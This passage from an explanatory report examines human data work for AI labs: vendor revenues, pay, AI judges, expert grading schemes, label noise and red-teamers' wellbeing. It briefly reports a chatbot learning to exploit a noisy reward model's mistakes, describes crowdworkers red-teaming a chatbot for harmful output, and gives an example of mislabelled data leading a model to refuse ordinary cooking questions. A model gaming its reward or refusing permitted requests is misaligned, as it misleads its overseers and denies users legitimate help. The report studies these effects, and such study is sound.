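Frontier labs still buy a lot of human work, but much of the money now goes to professionals recruited by American vendors. A Kenyan or Ghanaian ruling would not affect them. Courts in countries that host annotation work matter most when a lab needs local people, for example to judge answers in Amharic or record Kenyan English. No lab publishes how much of its data comes from each country, so outsiders can only estimate how much of it any court can influence.

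### What the labs buy now

*How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) repeats a TIME estimate that each major lab spends roughly $1 billion a year on human data. Lu writes for a recruiting company that benefits from a booming market, and no lab seems to have confirmed the figure.

But vendors' revenue makes it believable. Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from developers of large AI models. These figures come from a financial document described in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026), which names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among Mercor's clients. Mercor's revenue for those six months was about 4,000 times what OpenAI paid Sama for its labels in 2021 and 2022.

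Mercor passes about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, or some $410 million in half a year. The company says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). If that number held throughout the period, the average person earned about $525 a week. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. Most contractors must earn far less than that hourly rate or get only a few hours' work.

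Chinese labs buy from American vendors too. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with these vendors. Mercor wants more of this business and plans to open an office in Asia, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

Labs used to buy mostly labels, but 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) describes a market for tasks, simulated workplaces and programs that check a model's work. In China, a record of how someone used an app sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete recording of a work task sells for around 10,000 yuan. Changes in training explain much of this shift.

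### AI models as judges

A model can do the comparisons that annotators used to do. In the earlier example about ibuprofen, the developer would show a model both answers and a written principle, such as "prefer the answer that prevents an accidental overdose", and record the model's choice. The developer then trains the reward model on these choices as usual. According to Lambert's textbook, a human comparison costs a dollar or more, and an AI comparison costs less than a cent.

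In 2022, Anthropic tried replacing some human labelling with a model's output, a method it called Constitutional AI. It used a model to pick the less harmful answer in about 183,000 comparisons, while people still picked the more helpful answer in about 135,000.

People still have to write the principles and check samples of the AI judge's choices. Checks matter because a model that wrongly prefers confident answers will do so every time, whereas a thousand annotators will make different mistakes. Lab staff presumably write most of the principles, but the labs do not say where the checkers live.

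AI judges have not replaced outside workers entirely. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" as work that people do for it through data work platforms. Its 2025 card for Claude 4 used almost the same sentence, so the wording is poor evidence of how much of this work remains. Anthropic also says it trains on synthetic data from other models, but does not say in what proportion.

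### Answers that a computer can check

A program can check some of a model's answers without a human rater, by comparing a maths answer with the known solution or running code to see whether it passes the tests. 凤凰网 cites this kind of feedback to explain why models improved faster at programming than at writing advertisements or financial analysis.

In one common training method, the model attempts the same problem several times and a program gives each attempt one point or none, without an annotator reading any of them. If three of eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.375, so each correct attempt scores 0.625 above average and each wrong one 0.375 below. Training then makes the model more likely to use the approaches in the correct attempts.

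If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Labs therefore keep needing new problems of suitable difficulty, and as models improve, fewer people can write them. Someone also has to check that the tests are sound. 硅星人Pro reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems for evaluating models, and that a check of 138 of its problems found serious faults in 59.4 per cent.

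Even code still gets human ratings, because a program can run and still be unreadable to an experienced engineer. Business Insider's *Inside the unseen operation to turbocharge Claude Code* reports that about 1,000 software engineers give feedback on Anthropic's coding tool through the vendor Snorkel AI, and that two of them said they earned $280 a task. The engineers work in various parts of the world, but no breakdown by country has been published.

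### Paying experts to write the marking scheme

Most professional work has no automatic test, so labs pay people to create one. For example, a lawyer might write a question from a tenant asking whether her landlord can keep her deposit, along with an ideal answer and a list of scoring criteria. The list could give four points for stating the legal deadline, three for asking where the tenant lives, and two for suggesting a written demand. A second model scores each answer from the model being trained against the list. An answer that states the deadline and suggests the written demand earns six points out of nine, a reward of 0.67.

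If a lawyer who charges $400 an hour spends an hour on the criteria, and the lab uses them to mark 10,000 attempts, her work costs only four cents an attempt.

凤凰网 follows one such worker under the name Katya, a former journalist who lost her content marketing work to AI. Several hundred people on her first Mercor project were writing questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria. She had to install monitoring software for the job. Two days after she began, the project stopped without warning, and Mercor later cancelled it. Her work was no more secure than labelling was in Nairobi, though it may require more expertise.

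Her second project, which was closer to ordinary annotation, was to judge how well a chatbot had followed instructions and whether its tone was right. The users in these conversations seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. So labs still buy this kind of human rating, and the raters do not necessarily live where the users do.

### What still depends on particular places

*Where does AI come from?* found that the location and organisation of data work vary with the kind of work, which affects wages and job security. Silva counted 18 suppliers for Amazon and 15 each for Google and Microsoft. A supplier's address is a poor guide to where its work is done. Of the 30 suppliers in her survey, 20 have their headquarters in the United States, although workers in poorer countries do much of the labour.

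Language is the strongest reason for a lab to keep annotation work in a particular country. A lab needs a Kikuyu speaker to tell whether an answer in Kikuyu is insulting, and most Kikuyu speakers live in Kenya. AI models used to judge answers are likely to be least reliable in the languages that models handle badly, where labs most need answers checked. Anthropic acknowledges that the quality of its models' output varies by language. A lab could hire Kikuyu speakers in Minnesota, but it would have fewer to choose from and would pay them much more.

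Voice data has a similar limit. A developer can generate artificial speech only in accents that its software already imitates well. To capture how people in Kisumu sound on a bad phone line, the developer needs recordings of them. No public figures seem to exist on how much of this material frontier labs buy or from which countries.

Where image and video annotation is done depends more on wages than on local knowledge, since someone in Manila can outline a pedestrian in Phoenix. Silva cites Philippine workers at Scale AI who labelled data for Google's self-driving car business and reported earning less than the legal minimum wage. Models can draw the first outline for people to correct, so each image needs less labour than it once did. The glasses footage at Sama shows that developers were still sending such work abroad in 2026.

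Safety ratings vary more in how easily models can do them. A model can recognise an English bomb-making recipe, and labs increasingly use models for red-teaming too. A veiled threat in Tigrinya is harder to recognise, because the rater needs to know the language and the politics behind it. Moderation requires the same kind of knowledge, and the slang keeps changing.

Workers almost anywhere can provide general preference ratings in English, including in countries whose courts can easily reach the client. Workers in the United States helped improve Google's Gemini models through the contractor GlobalLogic. Silva reports that staff in Dublin at Covalen, whose services for Meta include AI training, went on strike in January 2026 over pay, redundancy terms and union recognition.

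### What labs disclose about the workers

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 13 AI developers on what they publish, with one point for information about data workers. To earn that point, a company must disclose the workers' pay, name any country where at least a quarter of them live, and describe their protections, or else admit that it does not know.

IBM earned this point and the 33 others for the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each earned at most three of the 34. Commercial secrecy cannot fully explain the difference, because IBM also has competitors. But IBM may have had less to hide, since its model was far smaller than the leading labs' models.

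In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI answered "Not disclosed" to questions about its sources of human data, the instructions it gives, and workers' pay, location and protection. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic said it uses its own teams and a variety of outside vendors, but treated the vendors' names as proprietary.

Anthropic discloses that its standard contract requires vendors of crowd work to meet minimum expectations for workers' wellbeing and to "consider implementing" best practices. A red-teamer could cite the minimum expectations if her vendor ignored them, but she might be unable to enforce the contract herself because she is not a party to it.

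Anthropic is even vaguer about pay. It says it works only with platforms that share its belief in "fair and ethical compensation", but gives no hourly figure or country, so a worker earning $2 an hour in Nairobi and one earning $40 in Chicago have no standard to check their pay against. The 2026 card is also less specific than its predecessor about the sources of training data. The Claude 4 card listed data-labelling services and paid contractors among them, but the summary of sources for Fable 5.1 mentions only "public and private datasets", and the card covers human workers in a separate paragraph.

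### Whom would a worker sue?

Sama's moderators knew they were reviewing Facebook posts, but managers told Katya only that she was working for "the client". A worker comparing two anonymous answers is unlikely to guess which company's model wrote them, especially since labs sometimes have workers rate rivals' models for comparison.

Suppose a woman in Alexandria rates search results through Clickworker, which *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) lists as a route to global clients. Clickworker sends her to UHRS, Microsoft's system for such tasks. If she isn't paid, the mistake could be in Microsoft's quality check, Clickworker's records or a separate payment service. She may have accepted terms from more than one company, and none of them needs an office in Egypt. Pidoux and colleagues found firms such as Sigma AI and Toloka AI using African workers without opening local offices, which means a local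 court has nobody to serve with legal papers and few assets it can seize.

Job titles add to the confusion. Pidoux and colleagues report that some African outsourcing companies describe all their work as "call centre services", even when the same person answers calls, moderates posts and labels data. That person might not know that the labels trained an AI model.

To find out who the client is, workers can sue the vendor and ask the judge to order it to name the client. Common law courts can also sometimes order a company that was involved in wrongdoing, even before the main claim begins, to identify the party responsible. Both routes require a lawyer, and according to Silva, one platform that Google used made workers waive the right to collective legal action.

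A union could demand the client's name during negotiations, but few annotators have a union with the power to do so. Fairwork (2025) rated online work platforms and credited six, including Appen, with recognising and dealing with organisations that represent workers. It found no collective governance or bargaining at any of them.

### Where a ruling would matter

The next table gives rough judgments based on this evidence. It assumes workers have won a ruling that improves their conditions and binds both the vendor and the lab.

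| Data | Where people do the work, as far as is known | How easily could a lab replace them? | Likely effect on the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation and safety ratings in local languages | Mostly where speakers live | With difficulty | Strong |
| Recordings of local speech | Where speakers live | With difficulty | Strong for that language |
| Image and video labels | Kenya, the Philippines and elsewhere | Within months | A disruption, then little |
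| General preference ratings in English | United States, Ireland and many other countries | Easily, in part with AI judges | Small |
| Experts' tasks and criteria | Unpublished, though many vendors are American | With difficulty in specialised fields | Moderate, mainly from American cases |
| Maths and code with automatic checks | Unpublished | People already do little of the marking | Hardly any |

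A lab might ignore a ruling that only raised its costs, but it would take one that interrupted scarce work more seriously. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion a year on human data and 2 per cent of that in Kenya (an invented share). A judgment that raised Kenyan costs by half would add $10 million, or 1 per cent of the budget. But if the judge stopped the work for three months, and the Kenyan team supplied the lab's only safety ratings in Amharic, the lab would have to release its next model with little idea of how it behaved in that language.

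If Kenya's August 2026 amendments take effect, they could remove even this influence over new work, though the lab would still notice if its contractor stopped delivering.

American courts can reach more of the expert work, partly because many vendors are based in the United States. A Filipino rater might be able to sue Scale AI in San Francisco, but California's wage laws generally protect only people who work in the state, so she could not count on the ABC test applying to her. Experts in California have a better claim, although the state exempts lawyers and doctors from that test while they are practising their professions. Writing grading criteria may not count as practising law. An expert paid $400 an hour earns far more than any minimum wage, so her dispute would be about expenses, overtime and unpaid training.

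These rulings would mostly affect future purchases. A lab that bought 500,000 comparisons in 2024 can keep using them after the vendor loses a case, and models trained on them remain in use. Privacy regulators have occasionally forced companies to delete models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, which ran a photo app, delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures. A labour court would more likely order the company to pay the people who made the data.

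## Do low pay, stress and insecure work make labels worse?

Low pay, stress and insecure work probably make some labels worse, but the effect depends on the task, and most of the evidence comes from short online jobs rather than offices like Sama's. The question matters to the lawsuits because if better conditions also produce better data, a lab has a commercial reason to accept them. Otherwise, workers can argue for them only on grounds of law and fairness.

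### Higher pay improves some kinds of work

In 2009 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts varied workers' pay on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* reports that the workers put images in order or found words in a jumble of letters. Better-paid workers completed more tasks, but the quality of their work was no higher. Mason and Watts thought that the extra money did not motivate people because those who earned more also valued their work more highly.

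Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) got a different result in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*. They asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 spelling mistakes inserted. The basic pay was 50 cents. After accepting the job, some workers learned they would earn another dollar if they found 75 per cent of the mistakes other workers had found. Others learned they would get the dollar whatever they did. Both groups found an average of 1.3 more mistakes than workers who were offered no bonus.

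The unconditional dollar helped, surprisingly, even though workers could have kept it after a careless job. Ho and colleagues suspected that workers still feared rejection. A client on Mechanical Turk can reject work, which costs the worker her pay and damages her rating. To test this, the researchers guaranteed some workers their basic pay if they found at least one mistake. Among workers with no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it.

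In this experiment, a little insecurity improved the work. That counts against the claim that insecurity always produces bad labels, though the risk of losing 50 cents is very different from the risk of losing a job and a work permit. The result may also explain why Mason and Watts found no effect from higher pay in their 2009 study. Ho and colleagues suggest that the instructions in that study had already shown workers what would count as acceptable, so higher pay gave them no reason to take more care.

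Other tasks gave mixed results. When 800 workers judged whether pairs of pictures were identical, those earning $1.50 did better than those earning 50 cents, and those earning 50 cents plus a possible dollar for accuracy did best. But bonuses made no clear difference when 220 people transcribed handwriting or when 400 transcribed heavily accented speech. The handwriting group already got about 95 per cent of the words right. The speech group averaged only 75 per cent without a bonus, but people who spent longer did no better, perhaps because they could not make out the words.

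Extra time helps with some preference tasks more than others. An annotator who compares two answers about a drug dose can look the dose up, so pay that rewards extra time might improve her label. Someone choosing the warmer of two condolence letters may gain little from a third reading. To find out whether extra time helps with a given task, Ho and colleagues suggest running a small, inexpensive pilot at a fixed rate and checking whether people who take longer do better work.

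Rewarding accuracy is harder when nobody knows the right answer. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance* points out that in the studies where pay improved quality, researchers could check the work objectively. One way around this is to pay raters for predicting their peers' answers, which produced more accurate work than a control condition in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*. This method works for questions with one correct answer, but with preference data it would pay annotators to guess what the majority prefers instead of reporting their own preferences.

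Higher pay sometimes reduced accuracy in an experiment on labelling disaster images described by Nesta, a British innovation foundation. This is only weak evidence that higher pay can make labels worse, because the researchers could not recruit enough participants and had to change the focus of the experiment.

How a vendor pays may matter as much as how much it pays. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of research on annotation, warns that a flat rate per item encourages speed over accuracy. At 30 cents a comparison, someone who takes one minute earns $18 an hour, while a colleague who takes three minutes to check the facts earns $6. But in *Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?* (2024), the researchers chose to pay per item because they feared that paying by time would harm quality. They also limited annotators to six hours a day to prevent fatigue, but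 did not test either choice.

Comparing well-paid annotators with badly paid ones would not be enough to show whether low pay makes labels worse. For *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), researchers hired two groups of four annotators at $15 an hour, then raised one group's pay to $18 because it was working quickly and its members agreed well with each other. A later comparison would show that the better-paid group did better work, even though its good work came before the raise.

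### Letting a chatbot do the work

Workers can also save effort by giving the task to a language model. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 people on Mechanical Turk in June 2023 to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's summaries and estimated that workers had used a model for 33 to 46 per cent of the 46 summaries submitted. Workers did this even though the job paid a decent rate, roughly $15 an hour.

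A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task with 168 people on Prolific, a platform that researchers use to recruit participants. About a third seemed to have used a model. In a further trial with 720 people, the estimated rate was 27.6 per cent with no restrictions and 15.9 per cent when the researchers asked people not to use a model and showed them the abstract as an image, so they could not copy the text. The summaries that models seemed to have written kept more of the essential terms than the human ones, but they were also much more alike, which is a serious loss for a lab that wants to know how different people judge an answer.

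Those figures are three years old, and more recent ones vary widely. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave 250 Americans a survey about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded their keystrokes and pasting. On the basic five-minute version, they suspected 8 per cent of Prolific participants and 83.7 per cent of Mechanical Turk participants of using a model. Both groups earned $1.25 and had approval ratings above 98 per cent, so neither pay nor past ratings explain the difference. About 41 per cent of the Mechanical Turk participants connected from closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together.

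The suspected users were also less careful elsewhere. Only 67.4 per cent answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9 per cent of the others. The leading chatbots all got it right, so the suspected users had perhaps used a model for the written answers and clicked at random on the rest. Preventing people from copying and pasting did not make them try harder. When Xu and Malkin did this on Mechanical Turk, 29.4 per cent of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy.

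These studies are about writing, which contains clues that a chatbot produced it. When a worker asks a chatbot which of two answers is better, the lab receives only the worker's click. It then pays human rates for a much cheaper AI judgment and records it as a human preference.

Some evidence suggests that this happens in commercial AI training. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom worked for Mercor. One had lost the job for using AI and told Cox, "I felt no joy in the work." A fourth person, who had trained models for various companies, admitted choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. Mercor said it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026) summarises a *New Scientist*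 investigation that contains similar admissions. According to leaked documents described by Futurism, a Scale AI programme for Google that was meant to employ experts received gibberish and chatbot-written text between March 2023 and April 2024.

This evidence suggests that boredom and resentment can matter as well as money, but it doesn't show how common the practice is among people who produce preference data.

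Attempts to catch workers who cheat with AI can make honest workers less secure. An internal document that Cox saw tells reviewers on OpenAI projects to judge the "overall pattern" of a person's work and not to explain why they suspect AI. Someone who writes unusually polished English could therefore lose the job without learning why. Academic researchers are also unsure how to respond. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers online, and 44 had noticed answers that seemed to be written by a model. Seventeen of the 44 rejected such work and seven withheld payment, while 13 took no action against the workers.

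### Pace, fatigue and fear of asking

Mahlet Yilma Lemma, the Nairobi moderator who swore that she had to review 500 to 1,000 items a day, also said that her instructions were to watch the first and last 15 seconds of each video, according to Kenya Law. At 1,000 items in eight hours, she would have had about 29 seconds for each, slightly less than the 30 seconds she was told to watch. The companies dispute the pace, and her testimony cannot show how often moderators made wrong decisions.

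The instruction could still cause mistakes. If a stabbing came two minutes into a four-minute video, a moderator who followed the instruction would miss it. Her decision would add to label noise, the gap between the recorded labels and the true ones, but a check based only on whether she had followed her instructions would mark it as correct. At the Barcelona centre, by contrast, Leandro had to watch each video in full, several times. His decisions may have been more accurate, but he saw far more of the material that made him ill.

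In a 1940s study of fatigue on monotonous tasks, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. This finding applies better to a moderator looking for rare violations among harmless posts than to an annotator who must judge every pair of responses. It still suggests that labels from the last hour of a shift are worth checking separately when a quota leaves no time for breaks.

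Insecure work can also lead people to keep working when they are tired. Katya, the Mercor contractor whom 凤凰网 followed, lost her first project without warning. The company then offered her another, with a training call 45 minutes later, on a Sunday evening. She accepted and kept rating conversations until she had to sleep. She might have stopped earlier if she had known the work would still be there in the morning.

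People who rate chatbots have described time pressure too. Fortune (2023) reported that some contractors for Google's Bard had as little as three minutes to check an answer. One Appen worker had to compare two answers about Florida's ban on gender-affirming care. Google replied that it did not rely on raters alone to improve the AI. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics among the complaints of American data workers. The union has an interest in publicising such complaints, but they closely match what workers elsewhere have said.

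Unclear instructions do more damage when workers are afraid to ask about them. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) studied three platforms used by workers in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina, using 55 interviews and 210 sets of instructions. They found that precarious conditions and dependence on the income made workers obey instructions, even though these reflected the client's view of the world. Similarly, one of the Nairobi moderators said under oath that her colleagues mistrusted one another because they feared being reported to management.

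Suppose an instruction tells annotators to mark every answer that mentions a weapon as dangerous, and one of them notices that this includes recipes that call for a sharp knife. If she can ask about it without risk, the lab may correct the rule within a day. If asking questions lowers her speed score, she will probably mark the recipes as dangerous, and so will the other annotators. Their labels will agree, but the model may learn to refuse ordinary cooking questions, such as how to fillet a fish.

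Better instructions can improve labels more than extra checking does. *Quality Assured* (2024) compared 216 annotators and 34 quality checkers at four annotation companies with 708 people on Mechanical Turk, using three types of instructions for outlining objects in images. The companies' annotators did better than the crowdworkers, but their internal checks added little, and improving the instructions made a much bigger difference. This is encouraging for labs because they can rewrite instructions without renegotiating pay, although they may need workers to tell them what is wrong with the instructions.

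### When annotators disagree

Annotators often disagree about chatbot answers even when a lab has chosen and trained them carefully. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the people who compared answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that year that the company's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63 per cent of the time. Both rates compare with the 50 per cent expected if two people chose between two answers at random.

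Agreement rates cannot show how much of the remaining 27 or 37 per cent is error and how much is difference of opinion. Suppose that 80 per cent of careful people would prefer answer A. Two of them chosen at random will agree 68 per cent of the time, because both pick A in 64 per cent of cases and both pick B in 4 per cent. If each also clicks the wrong button one time in ten, agreement falls to about 62 per cent. Agreement would also be about 62 per cent if nobody made mistakes and only 74 per cent of people preferred A.

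*CleanRM* (2026) proposes a way to train reward models on unreliable feedback. It describes annotators who value emotional validation and may choose a different answer from the "true" preference. Such a choice is wrong if the question is about mixing painkillers and the comforting answer is dangerous. But an annotator who prefers comfort to advice in a message to a grieving friend has made no mistake, and a method that corrects her label removes a real preference.

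*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates noise in the preference labels of HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons that Anthropic published, at 38.97 per cent. That is close to the 37 per cent of cases in which Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers disagreed, so much of this "noise" may be disagreement over close calls. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a lower range of 5 to 20 per cent for most real annotation noise.

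### What a wrong label does to the data

The simplest model of error assumes that each label has the same chance of ending up reversed, called the flip rate and written e. If a fraction p of careful annotators would choose A, the fraction of records that favour A is:

observed preference = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e) × p

If 80% of annotators prefer answer A and each annotator has a 10% chance of recording the wrong choice, 72% will prefer A and record it correctly, and 2% will prefer B but record A by mistake. The observed preference for A is therefore 74%, which is still a majority but a smaller one. A reward model trained on such data will score the two answers closer together than it should.

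A lab can make up for flipped labels by buying more data. The lead over an even split is 0.30 with perfect labels but 0.15 when the flip rate is 0.25. Random variation in a sample shrinks with the square root of its size, so detecting a lead half as large takes about four times as many labels. The number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the flip rate.

| Flip rate | Observed preference when the true one is 0.80 | Data needed, compared with perfect labels |
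|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.77 | 1.2 times |
| 0.10 | 0.74 | 1.6 times |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 4 times |
| 0.40 | 0.56 | 25 times |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | No amount is enough |

The same calculation shows when better conditions would pay for themselves. Suppose a lab pays $4 a comparison and has a flip rate of 0.10. It needs about 156,000 labels, costing $625,000, to learn as much as it would from 100,000 perfect ones. If better conditions halved the flip rate, about 123,000 labels would be enough, and the lab could pay up to $5.06 for each without spending more in total. That is a 27 per cent increase, some of which could go to wages, breaks or longer contracts.

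Halving the flip rate is an optimistic assumption, though. In the proofreading experiment, Ho and colleagues tripled people's pay, and they found only 1.3 more of the 20 mistakes. A lab might also find it simpler to buy three labels for every pair and use the majority's choice, which would cut a random error rate of 10 per cent to about 3 per cent.

Extra data and majority votes will not fix errors that annotators share. Suppose that 40 per cent of annotators are too rushed to read properly, and that 80 per cent of the others prefer a short, correct answer to a longer, wrong one. If the rushed annotators click at random, the correct answer is chosen 68 per cent of the time. If they always choose the longer answer, the correct one is chosen only 48 per cent of the time. The reward model then learns to score the wrong answer higher, and more labels collected under the same conditions would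 only reinforce the error.

Time pressure seems more likely to produce this second kind of error, because people in a hurry judge by things they can check quickly, such as length or a confident tone. If so, calculations based on randomly flipped labels understate the harm bad working conditions can do.

### How much noise can a model tolerate?

To test the effect of bad labels, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on ratings of how much better one answer was than another, after replacing some of the ratings with random ones. It then scored the models on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model can pick the better answer. The average score was 0.843 with the original ratings, 0.804 with a quarter of them randomised and 0.757 with half. When every rating was random, it was 0.532, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

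Reward models can therefore tolerate a fair amount of random error. They also did well when the researchers shifted ratings in a consistent way, scoring between 0.808 and 0.846. Such a shift is probably less harmful than a habit of choosing long answers, because it does not depend on what the answers contain.

The damage can grow when a developer uses the reward model to train a chatbot. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), researchers reversed 30 per cent of the labels, which is about as harmful as randomising 60 per cent. A chatbot trained with the resulting reward model won 48.7 per cent of its test comparisons, compared with 74.3 per cent for one trained with a clean reward model. As training continued, the first chatbot's answers began to get worse, according to a separate judge model, apparently because the chatbot had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

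Developers can partly correct for noisy labels mathematically. One method in *The Hitchhiker's Guide* adjusts the training penalty to account for the share of labels that are probably reversed, but the developer has to know that share, and the method assumes every label is equally likely to be reversed. *Optimal Transport* argues instead that labels on complex or ambiguous prompts are noisier than others. Correction can also do harm when the labels are good. In a test described in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), methods designed for noisy data did worse than the ordinary method when the researchers had added no noise.

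Human error can still affect training despite the shift towards answers that a computer can check, because a person may have written the solution that the computer checks them against. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong solutions rose. Losses were measurable when 20 to 30 per cent of solutions were wrong, and no level was clearly safe. An exhausted mathematician who gets a solution wrong could do more harm than an annotator who misjudges one pair of answers, because the program will use the wrong solution to mark every attempt at that problem.

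### Testing better conditions directly

None of these studies measured label quality before and after a court order, settlement or new contract improved workers' conditions. The pay experiments lasted minutes, and their participants did not depend on one employer for rent or a work permit. In the noise experiments, researchers created the errors themselves, so the results cannot show how many errors come from tiredness or fear. Fairwork rates companies on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, which could help identify vendors that have improved, but it does not measure label accuracy.

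A simple comparison of labels before and after a change could mislead. As a lab's models improve, the two answers in each pair may become harder to tell apart, and agreement among annotators would then fall even if they were working more carefully. The lab might also rewrite its instructions in the same month, which could affect the labels too.

A vendor could avoid both problems by introducing the change in stages. For example, a firm with 200 annotators could choose 100 at random to receive secure contracts and a limit on daily items three months before the others. Both groups would do the same work under the same instructions, and the lab would mix in test pairs that experts had already judged. Detecting a fall in the error rate from 10 to 8 per cent would take about 3,200 test labels from each group, or 32 per person. In practice it would take somewhat more, because one person's mistakes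 tend to resemble each other.

That is a small cost for a company buying hundreds of thousands of labels. Some useful records may already exist. For example, Google could have compared the work of Appen's American raters before and after they won their raise, though Silva's account includes no such comparison.

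## What would court-ordered protections do to safety and red-team data?

Protecting people who write and rate harmful material would probably give a lab less safety data at first, though the labels might be more accurate. The greater worry is gaps in the data, because a lab could lose the only people it has to judge the worst material or a less common language. The closest to a test so far is a 2023 Kenyan court order for psychiatric care, which concerned moderators and which the Court of Appeal set aside. There is no comparison of labels from before and after such protections, so estimates have to start from research on the work itself.

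### How people red-team a model

Some labs red-team with their own security staff. Others hire outside experts for a project or reward members of the public who report faults, according to *When Testing AI Tests Us*. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) points out that companies usually keep the work confidential. As a result, one of the most detailed public accounts is an early one from Anthropic.

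*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 324 American crowdworkers who tried to make a chatbot misbehave. After each message, the worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one. Each session therefore produced both red-team data and preference data, and Anthropic used many of these choices to train a reward model that gave harmful answers low scores.

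Even a large red-team dataset can reflect the ideas of a fairly small group. The workers made 38,961 attempts to get harmful output from the models, but about 50 people made roughly 80 per cent of them. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, 94 were white. The researchers saw no attempts to obtain harmful code, although the models could write code.

Anthropic warned the workers about the material, let them choose their own topics and encouraged breaks. A smaller group reviewed other people's conversations. They could preview each conversation and choose to skip it, earned at least $20 an hour regardless of how fast they worked, and shared a chat channel with the researchers.

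The reviewers seemed to cope well, with an average score of 0.31 for feeling upset on a scale from 0 to 4. But the survey was optional and produced only 49 responses from 15 people, and it did not cover the 307 workers recruited through Mechanical Turk. The survey is weak evidence that red-teaming is safe, especially for someone who does it for months.

### What the work does to people

More recent studies are less reassuring. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 South Koreans who had attended universities outside Seoul, whose graduates often face prejudice. The participants spent up to 45 minutes trying to make chatbots express that prejudice. Their distress rose sharply, and five reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support.

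Yet 14 of the 20 thought the session was too short, and some felt they were protecting their community. Nobody reported lasting distress to the researchers, but the study had no comparison group and measured distress only immediately before and after the task. It shows that red-teaming can upset people within an hour, but not that it makes them ill.

*AURA* (2024) surveyed 67 moderators, data labellers and red-teamers and interviewed 22. People who spent more hours with harmful material, or worked longer without a break from it, tended to sleep worse. Some red-teamers felt worse about themselves the better they became at the job. Only nine of the 67 did any red-teaming. Most respondents were full-time employees, so the survey may understate the strain on freelancers.

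There is more evidence about moderators. Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 of roughly 200 moderators at one international company for *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. Almost a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The survey cannot establish that the content caused the distress, because people who are already unwell may find more of what they see distressing.

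The Kenyan moderators had little medical evidence in 2023, but they have since added to it. Stockwell (2024) reported in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* that in December 2024 their lawyers filed diagnoses of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions for more than 140 people. Firstpost Africa reported that 144 of the 185 claimants were assessed, all of them volunteers. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* reported that 81 per cent of those assessed had severe or extremely severe PTSD, with symptoms that lasted at least a year after they left the job.

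Volunteers in a lawsuit may be sicker than their colleagues, but even if none of the other 41 claimants had severe PTSD, the rate among all the claimants would be about 63 per cent. The psychiatrist who examined the volunteers blamed the work. The court has yet to decide whether he is right, and nobody had assessed the moderators before they were hired.

### Warnings and the right to refuse

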